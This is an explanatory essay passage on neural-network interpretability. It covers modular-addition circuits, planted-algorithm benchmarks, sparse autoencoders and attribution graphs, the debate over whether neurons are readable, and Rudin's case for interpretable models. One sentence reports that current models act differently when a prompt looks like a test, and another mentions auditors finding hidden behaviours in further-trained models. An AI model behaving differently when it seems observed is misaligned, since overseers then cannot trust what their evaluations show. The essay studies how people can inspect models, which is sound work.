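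Researchers have since disputed whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets people identify a number from its remainders. For instance, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and a few frequencies together single out one number. If this is right, the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, as it did in the trained networks.

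For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found that the signals reaching the neurons formed nearly the same flat disc in both. After training hundreds of networks of their own, they concluded that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". Their proof assumes that each neuron's input is a simple sum of two waves, one for each number, and they checked this assumption by experiment.

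If they are right, the usual description of the middle step was wrong, at least in Zhong and colleagues' version, in which attention multiplies the two inputs' waves together. The findings about the circles at the input and the cosine scores at the output still hold, as do the ablation results. Still, researchers were revising one step in the account of a very small and heavily studied network almost three years after its publication. They could do this because the weights were public, which is a good reason to publish weights even when the developer already has an explanation.

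*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had earlier extended Nanda and colleagues' account to other operations, including composing permutations (ways of reordering a list). But according to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later reverse engineered permutation networks trained under identical conditions and found a different method.

### Networks with a known answer

Reversals like these are hard to rule out because researchers have no known algorithm to check their findings against when they study an ordinary trained network. They have therefore built networks whose algorithm they know in advance, to test whether a method recovers it. *Tracr* (2023) compiles a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what the layers of a transformer can do.

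However, compiled networks are unrealistically tidy, because most of their weights are zero and their features never overlap. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 small transformers to contain planted algorithms, nearly all of them from such programs. During training, they ran a network on one input but replaced the activity of one part with its activity on another input. They made the matching swap in the program and penalised the network if the two outputs differed. They also swapped the activity of parts that had no role in the program, and penalised any change in the output. The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary networks.

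Gupta and colleagues then ran five automated circuit-finding methods on 16 of these networks and scored each method by how well it separated the planted connections from the rest. The table compares ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that affect the output, with the other four. An effect size of 0.5 means no difference, and 1 means ACDC always scored higher.

| Method compared with ACDC | Effect size in ACDC's favour | Statistically significant? |
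|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.91 | Yes |
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.74 | Yes |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 0.54 | Yes |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.56 | No |

An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits that people had found by hand, showed no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, so having planted circuits to check against helped. But the planted circuits are an imperfect standard. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the planted circuit with its average activity, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63 to 100 percent. They suspect that changing so much at once pushes a network outside its normal range. They also warn that the networks are very small and each implement one algorithm, so a method that scores well on them may not work on a large model.

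*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) later tried to recover the whole program by training a second model to translate compiled weights back into RASP code. The model reproduced the original program exactly in over 30 percent of cases, and over 70 percent of its programs computed the same function as the original. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses both compiled networks and more realistic versions of them to study when two networks share an interpretation.

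Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, applied the idea to small transformers trained in the ordinary way. Their procedure treats the network as one large program, deletes whatever has little effect on the output, and replaces learned parts with simple standard operations where possible. They count a program as faithful if its predictions match the network's on at least 90 percent of inputs.

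The procedure often produced short, readable programs, such as one that finds the majority symbol by counting and one that matches brackets. It worked on networks that could handle longer inputs than they had trained on, and failed on those that could not. Huang and colleagues take this to suggest that the networks it failed on have tangled mechanisms that don't resemble a program. That seems plausible, though the procedure may have missed programs that were there.

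### From small networks to large ones

All these tasks have short, exact solutions, but predicting a loan default or the next word of a sentence may not. Even when a short solution exists, the network's method may not be obvious. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a person might do modular addition with simple carrying, and that researchers understood the network's strategy "only … in retrospect". Researchers could recognise the strategy partly because mathematicians already knew the trigonometry it used. A method that relied on unfamiliar mathematics, or on thousands of weak patterns, would be harder to recognise.

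Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis of one small network on one task took "significant amounts of manual effort", and that larger models would need automated methods. Huang and colleagues' procedure automates some of this work, but only for small models and formal problems. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list modular arithmetic among results on toy models. They warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

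According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues nonetheless found something similar in a language model. Llama-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion weights, uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for many kinds of addition, including plain sums and questions such as which month comes six months after August or which day comes five days after Wednesday. This is a good reason to expect the model to answer new sums correctly, as long as it keeps using those neurons for them. The finding covers only one of the many things the model does.

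## How much of a large language model can be read

The 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are one readable part of a model that does many other things. Researchers have recovered the whole algorithm for modular addition, but nobody has done this for a large language model. Experts disagree widely about how much of these models they can read. In 2026 one researcher estimated that about 90 percent of neurons in a large model have one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted separately. Another wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models.

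Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token. Layers of neurons alternate with attention layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Every layer reads from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its results to it. Each neuron adds its output multiplied by a fixed pattern of numbers set during training.

### Why single neurons looked unreadable

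The simplest way to read a network is to take one neuron at a time, find the inputs that activate it most strongly, and see what they have in common. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues did this with InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. In *Zoom In* (2020), they described a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it appears to have several unrelated meanings.

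Language models looked harder to read. For *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers graded the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the grader couldn't even guess what it was for. That year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started counted about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Suppose a network has to represent three features (car, cat and dog) with only two neurons, whose outputs can be negative. Each feature gets a pattern across both neurons instead of its own neuron. A car produces outputs of 0.8 and 0.6, a cat 0.8 and −0.6, and a dog 0 and 1. A later neuron can check for a car by multiplying the first output by 0.8 and the second by 0.6, then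 adding the results. The same method works for the other patterns.

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Car score | Cat score | Dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.6 |
| Cat | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.28 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Cat and dog together | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the scores are right for every picture that shows one thing, but a picture of a cat and a dog is scored as a car. The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs of things people write about.

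Someone who looked only at neuron 1 would see it respond equally to cars and cats. Under superposition, that pairing has no deeper reason, since many other ways of packing the three features would have worked about as well. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing from a neuron's mixture of meanings.

### Separating the features

If features overlap, researchers have to separate them before they can read them. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the model's internal activity. *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) explains that an ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a smaller layer and then rebuilds it, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses a larger layer. That layer has room for more features than the model has neurons, and an extra term in the loss keeps most of its values near zero.

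In its standard form it works like this:

- Each feature's strength is a weighted sum of the model's activity plus a bias, with negative totals set to zero.
- The rebuilt activity is the sum of every feature's pattern multiplied by its strength.
- Loss = (sum of squared differences between real and rebuilt activity) + λ × (sum of feature strengths).

Researchers choose λ. A larger λ makes the descriptions of the activity shorter but less accurate. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the autoencoder has already found the car, cat and dog patterns. The table compares possible descriptions of two of the pictures above.

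| Picture | Description | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Car at 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Car | Cat at 1, dog at 1.2 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Car | Car at 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |
| Cat and dog | Cat at 1, dog at 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cat and dog | Car at 5/6, cat at 1/6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For the car, the penalty correctly rules out the strange description in terms of a cat and a dog, but it also makes the autoencoder understate the car a little, at 0.95, so the rebuilt activity is slightly wrong. For the cat and dog, a false description that rebuilds the activity perfectly has a lower loss than the true one. A low loss therefore does not prove that the autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

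The features were much easier to read than neurons. The median feature scored 12 on the scale where the median neuron scored 0. Marks, Rager and colleagues then built circuits out of such features, because earlier circuits consisted of neurons and attention components that were hard to interpret. A person could look through one of these circuits and delete features that had nothing to do with the task, which made a classifier work better on new data.

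### One traced answer

Anthropic took this furthest in 2025 with attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. The method uses transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder takes the same input as a layer and approximates the layer's output using a small number of active features, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the layer's activity.

Researchers replace the model's neuron layers with transcoder features. For a given prompt, they keep the attention layers' behaviour from the original model and add error terms to correct for the transcoder's mistakes. Each feature's input is then the sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. For example, a feature with an activity of 3 and a connection of strength 0.4 to a later feature contributes 1.2 to that feature's input. The graph shows the largest contributions.

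In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Their graph of the model's computation showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated others that promote the name of a capital city. The two paths met at features that promote "Austin". Another path led from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

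The researchers tested this in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features instead. The model's answer became "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, since the answer would not depend on the Texas features if the model had only memorised "Dallas, Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also leave out how the attention layers select which tokens to draw on. This work shows that people can follow some of a large model's reasoning, but a developer who promised such an explanation for every answer would have failed most of the time.

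### What the substitutes leave out

Autoencoders and transcoders describe an imperfect substitute for the model. To test the substitute, researchers can put the rebuilt activity back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate was for a single layer, but tracing circuits through features requires inserting autoencoders in many layers at once. OpenAI researchers reported a similar loss in 2024 for an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, equivalent to losing about nine-tenths of the training compute.

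Bushnaq also explained why these errors had attracted little attention. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because at the low end even a small improvement takes an enormous amount of extra training. But papers usually reported the loss on an ordinary scale, where the two rises look the same. An autoencoder could miss half of a model's features and still raise the loss only slightly.

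Another worry is that these methods find meaning where there is none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis produced apparent signs of social emotion. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) cite similar findings that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. The Dallas graph has better support than most explanations because swapping in California produced the right new answer.

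In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to reverse engineer models in full to using partial understanding on particular safety problems. Nanda had earlier led the work that recovered the modular addition algorithm. The team had found progress toward full reverse engineering disappointing. In tests earlier that year, features from sparse autoencoders had been worse at spotting harmful requests than simple classifiers that the team trained directly on the model's activity. The team also thought that researchers without a practical task to measure themselves against could easily believe they were making progress when they weren't. Current models also already misbehaved in ways worth studying directly, such as acting differently when a prompt looked like a test.

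The team based this decision on where it expected its effort to be most productive, and did not prove that full reverse engineering is impossible. In the same month, Google DeepMind released a large set of autoencoders and transcoders for its open Gemma 3 models. The decision was still discouraging, because the team included some of the people best placed to judge what is feasible.

### The return to neurons

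In October 2026 Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers gave up on interpreting neurons because they had misread the evidence. Cammarata had helped produce much of that evidence, and he now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup with a commercial interest in how much of a model can be read. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

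The essay starts with InceptionV1, where one neuron responded to both cats and cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the neuron was responding to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. *Zoom In* had also shown a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata took this to be superposition, meaning that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and that this was the only such circuit the researchers ever showed.

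He blames the messy late layers of InceptionV1 on its design and on weak tools. When he first studied the network, he could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He has since trained a version of the same size on the same data, with later improvements to the architecture, and finds 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger networks had separate neurons for particular cars. Under superposition, a smaller network should instead pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

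That last result seems to be the strongest part of the case, because superposition was meant to explain what happens when a network has too few neurons. But the result concerns image recognition, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

For language models, he attributes most of the apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by responding to one pattern and extends to related ones during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

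Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion weights, roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a pole. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He warns that the figures depend on how much weight a reader gives weak responses and on what counts as "one thing". For example, his Titanic neuron also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

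The contrast with 1.7 percent in 2023 is less dramatic than it looks, because the OpenAI project studied GPT-2, a much older model, with cruder tools and a different standard for success. Some of the rise must come from better tools and some from a looser idea of what counts as one job, but the two percentages alone don't show how much each contributed.

### Tests of the neuron view

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published more systematic measurements in November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. In each layer, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 7.8 percent, and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Most of what these neurons do at any one moment therefore depends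 on a small, strongly active minority, so a reader has far fewer neurons to examine.

AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, and the researchers checked how well each description predicted its neuron's behaviour:

- A second model used the description to tell whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, with 95 percent accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- With the neuron switched off, outputs simulated from the description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage.
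- Agents used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Distinguishing the passages that activate a neuron most strongly from random text is fairly easy, since even a vague description would often be enough. Repairing the damage is a harder test, but it covers only the neuron's strong responses. Tigges and colleagues found that their descriptions were most precise for the strongest responses, and they accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

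Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during a fellowship at Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute rather than what activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in text about the writer of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, this neuron has two unrelated meanings, but it does the same thing in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons mostly stand for related concepts.

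Research from outside Goodfire also supports the neuron view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already shown in January 2026 that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published transcoders and found that many of their features were copies of single neurons. These copies accounted for over half of all feature activity in the later layers, and they were the only features that reliably reappeared when a transcoder was retrained from a different starting point. Some of the most dependable results from learned features may therefore have been results about neurons.

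With a small learned correction, the most active neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but transcoders rebuilt its internal activity more accurately. Transcoders also picked up finer distinctions. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for features that stood for particular two-word phrases and found one for 75.6 percent of the phrases in a transcoder, but for almost none in neurons. A neuron's strongest responses were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones were more mixed.

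Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where many layers have to share one list of numbers, but not in the neurons, where it would cause too much interference. If so, part of the communication between layers would still be hard to read even if the neurons were readable.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

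Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, counting the neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed kept rising.

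| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

A person who spent one minute on each of the 286,000 neurons would need more than six months without a break to get through one token. This is consistent with the finding that most neurons have one main job, but it means that a model with readable parts can still be unreadable as a whole. The problem grows with the size of the model.

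inneratom-ai also questions the 7.8 percent. It leaves out a shared expert that is active for every token, and including it raises the share of active neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept to about 18 percent. (Choosing the strongest neurons from all of them together brings the share needed down to 12 percent.) In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent neatness came from the way the model sorts tokens among experts. Nobody has yet run that check on the model in Goodfire's study.

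The 2.9 percent figure deserves some suspicion, given Bushnaq's warning about small rises at the low end of the scale. The deleted 92 percent of activity contributes little on average, but it may matter a good deal for rare or difficult text.

Other Goodfire researchers have asked how much of a model's behaviour small groups of neurons can explain. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly mattered together. They then tested on new prompts whether removing each group substantially changed the prediction, and whether keeping only that group, plus a few neurons that are almost always important, preserved it. A group had to pass both tests.

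One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is normally "essential", but it becomes "crucial" when the six neurons are removed. In a random sample of prompts that ended in "an", removing the six changed the probability of the model's first choice by 0.42 on average. Keeping the six, plus four neurons that are always important, and removing the rest of the 86,016 in those layers changed it by only 0.08.

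The method found thousands of small groups of neurons, which handle things such as plurals, closing brackets, copying names and multiplication. Together they explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7 percent, and at least twelve of the model's 32 layers on 3.3 percent. Shilov and colleagues think the unexplained prompts may involve computations that small groups of neurons don't carry out, or groups that their search missed. Their figures are much lower than Cammarata's and come closer to measuring how much of a model's work people can account for.

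### Scar and Simba

In Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B receives a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar, the lion who kills the father of the hero, Simba. With 18 "Lion King" neurons removed, the model answers "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" drops to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked what this proves about the 18 neurons. He ran similar tests on three smaller models, using questions that need an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" For each question, he selected 12 neurons, recorded their activity while the model answered the simpler question "Who is the main character?", and copied that activity into the model as it answered the full question. Twelve neurons have 4,096 possible subsets, so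 he could test all of them.

Copying all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying 12 random neurons never did. But all 12 were rarely needed. For the *Lion King* question, four were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened mostly when the model was less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

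In a still smaller model, he also found a group of 12 neurons that passed the usual checks without carrying the information they seemed to carry. Switching them off reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27 percent, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. But giving them the values they took on questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. They supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any answer, and there was no sign that they held information about Paris in particular.

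Yavuz's models had at most 1.7 billion weights, and he did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons. His results still show that in real language models, as in toy networks, several different circuits can explain the same behaviour. Shilov and colleagues saw something similar in the "an" group, whose neurons are redundant: removing any one does almost no damage, but removing several does. So if a developer reports that certain neurons produced an answer, others may have been able to produce it too.

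Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, disputes both camps' assumption that a direction in a model's activity stands for one concept, and that a larger amount of that direction means more of the concept. Hewitt trained one pattern of numbers, and adding it to a model's activity at four different strengths steered the model toward four different tasks. Adding together two patterns that each steered toward one task could steer the model toward an unrelated third task. Because Hewitt deliberately searched for these patterns, they don't show how often a model's ordinary activity behaves this way, but they do show that a label that fits at one strength can be wrong at another.

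### Why 90 percent and 0.01 percent can both be honest

MIT Technology Review collected the best-known doubts about Cammarata's essay, which *Media Monitor* summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Nanda called the work interesting but said it does not significantly change the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to explain neural networks mathematically, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

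Potts's objection is somewhat weaker now, because Tigges and colleagues and the Anthropic fellows published their measurements after he made it. Hilton's objection is harder to answer with more labels, because he and Cammarata count different things.

Cammarata counts neurons one at a time and asks whether each has a main job that a person can name. Hilton's figure covers all of the model's inner workings, including how the neurons affect one another, what the attention layers do, and how all this produces a particular answer. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons and eight billion weights, so labeling every neuron would give one short phrase for about every 17,000 weights. In the three-neuron signature network, the labels "at least one" and "not both" revealed nearly the whole method because only one other neuron used the outputs of the two labeled neurons.

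A model could have good labels for nearly all its parts but a complete explanation for almost none of its answers. Suppose an answer depends on 88 neurons, and each neuron's label has an independent 90 percent chance of being accurate enough. The chance that all 88 labels are accurate enough is 0.9^88, or just under 0.01 percent. Hilton did not get his figure this way, and a real explanation can still hold if a few labels are bad.

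Which figure is more useful also depends on the purpose. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but recalls that researchers took up reverse engineering partly to find harmful behaviour that nobody expected. A label that predicts a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may be a poor guide to its behaviour on a prompt unlike anything in the test. The 90 percent figure is therefore more informative for somebody who wants to know what a model is generally about, but Hilton's is better for somebody who wants assurance that it contains nothing dangerous, although his figure is a rough judgement and not a measurement.

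### What a developer could disclose

These measures support different kinds of disclosure. Amodei gives mortgages as an example of decisions that the law requires lenders to explain, which can legally prevent a lender from using an opaque language model to assess applications.

The developer could publish a catalogue that describes each of the model's neurons, with a score for how well the description predicts its neuron's activity. A regulator could search the catalogue for neurons that respond to race or neighbourhood, switch them off, and see whether the decisions change. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons help auditors discover hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.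 But the catalogue would not explain why the model refused a particular applicant. Even if it listed no neuron for race, the model might still infer race from a combination of neurons whose labels seem unrelated to race.

An attribution graph or a neuron circuit could partly explain a particular refusal. To present it honestly, the developer would have to state how much of the result came from error terms, how much of the model the circuit covers, and whether a different group of neurons could have produced the same result. On present evidence, many applicants would get no useful graph.

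A developer would need something close to a full account of the model to state that it uses no other considerations, or that no unusual application would trigger different behaviour. No developer can honestly say that about a large language model today. Nearly all the neuron evidence also comes from open-weight models, and testingthewaters points out that outsiders can't tell whether the methods carry over to commercial models with secret architectures. The companies that own those models could run the same tests and publish the scores, good or bad.

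## Models built to be readable and their accuracy

A developer who cannot work out what a trained model does could instead train an interpretable model, which people can follow. The usual objection is that such a model would be less accurate, but the size of the loss depends mainly on the kind of data. The loss is often small for data in tables, such as loan records, but nobody has built an interpretable language model that performs nearly as well as the best chatbots.

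### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) calls it a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim mostly concerns data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of late payments. On such data, Rudin writes, neural networks and other complicated methods often do no better than a short list of rules.

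The main example is COMPAS, the secret reoffending score. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules did about as well. They predict an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

If clerks mistype 1 percent of the 130 or so answers that COMPAS needs, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error. We can learn little about machine learning from COMPAS, because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could probably understand it if its owner published it. Still, the comparison shows that keeping COMPAS secret protects no extra accuracy.

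A 2018 competition run by FICO, the credit-scoring company, is better evidence. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicts who will default on credit, and then to explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted a readable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as the black boxes.

Rudin also worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City. The accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, but researchers who could read their models found mistakes in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

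If a readable model does as well as a black box, opacity is the developer's choice. Rudin thinks profit is one motive, since a company can charge for each prediction from a secret model but would struggle to charge for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. Readable models also take more computing and more knowledge of the subject to build. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least making developers report how well readable models did.

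Rudin rejects the common compromise of explaining a black box afterward. She argues that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, and one that matches it 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent. This argument doesn't cover every explanation, because one can be exactly true of a single decision without reproducing the whole model, as the sufficient reasons for the loan approval were.

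### A model with five terms

One of Rudin's examples is a scoring system for the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. A program called RiskSLIM chose both the questions and the points:

- two or more prior arrests: 1 point;
- a longer record of arrests: 1 further point;
- a prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance: 1 point;
- aged 18 to 24 at release: 1 point;
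- aged 40 or over at release: −1 point.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

The percentages follow the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)).

Suppose a woman leaves prison at 22 with one prior arrest, for breaking a local ordinance. She gets one point for the arrest and one for her age, and a score of 2 means a risk of 73.1 percent. With the same record, she would score 1 at age 30, for a risk of 50 percent, and 0 at age 40, for a risk of 26.9 percent. She can see that being 22 rather than 30 adds 23 percentage points, and she can check whether the arrest on file is really hers. She can't learn from the model why young people are arrested more often, or whether it is fair to hold her age against her.

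The program behind the Broward County rules, CORELS, looks for the list of rules that minimises this total:

(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, the list includes a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is very hard in the worst case, but CORELS found it for the Broward County data in under a minute.

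An additive model works like a scoring system but gives each input a curve instead of a few points. The model adds up the values from the curves, so a person can see the whole effect of one input, such as age, by looking at its curve.

A model that only adds up a separate number for each input could not replace the signature network, which catches forms with exactly one of two boxes signed. The two half-signed forms would both need totals above zero, so their sum would be above zero. But the empty form and the fully signed form use the same four numbers, and their totals must both be zero or less, so the same sum cannot be above zero. Modern additive models therefore include terms for pairs of inputs, which people can view as maps. They still lose accuracy where combinations of many inputs matter most, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out.

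### Why accurate simple models often exist

Rudin's explanation involves the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy falls within a chosen distance of the best model's. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Suppose a lender has records of 800 past borrowers and knows whether each had a steady job, savings and a guarantor. These three facts divide the borrowers into eight groups, say of 100 people each. In five groups, 80 of the 100 people had the same outcome, either repaying or defaulting. In the other three, the split was 52 to 48. The most accurate model on these records predicts the majority outcome in every group and is correct for 556 borrowers, or 69.5 percent.

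Reversing the decision for a closely split group adds only four mistakes. Eight models are therefore within 12 mistakes, or 1.5 percentage points, of the best. The best one may be an untidy list of exceptions, while another of the eight may be as simple as "approve anyone with a steady job". The simple model might even do better on new borrowers, because a split of 52 to 48 could easily reverse among them.

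Rudin argues that when many different models are almost equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple. She points out that very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data, which suggests that there are often many such models. Her argument gives a reason to expect a simple model but doesn't prove that one exists.

The argument also depends on how much noise there is. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on events that no form records, which limits how accurate any model can be. A photograph usually contains enough information to determine whether it shows a cat, so a complicated model can improve more on a simple one.

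A large Rashomon set also lets developers choose between models that can treat the same person differently. In the lender's case, 300 of the 800 borrowers would get a loan under some of the eight models but not others.

### Comparisons on tables of data

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that had tested both kinds of model on a total of 430 datasets. It found no consistent winner. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and with more inputs, although this advantage shrank over time. The review is weak evidence about the best current methods because most of the networks were small. Of those whose depth was reported, 70 percent had only one hidden layer.

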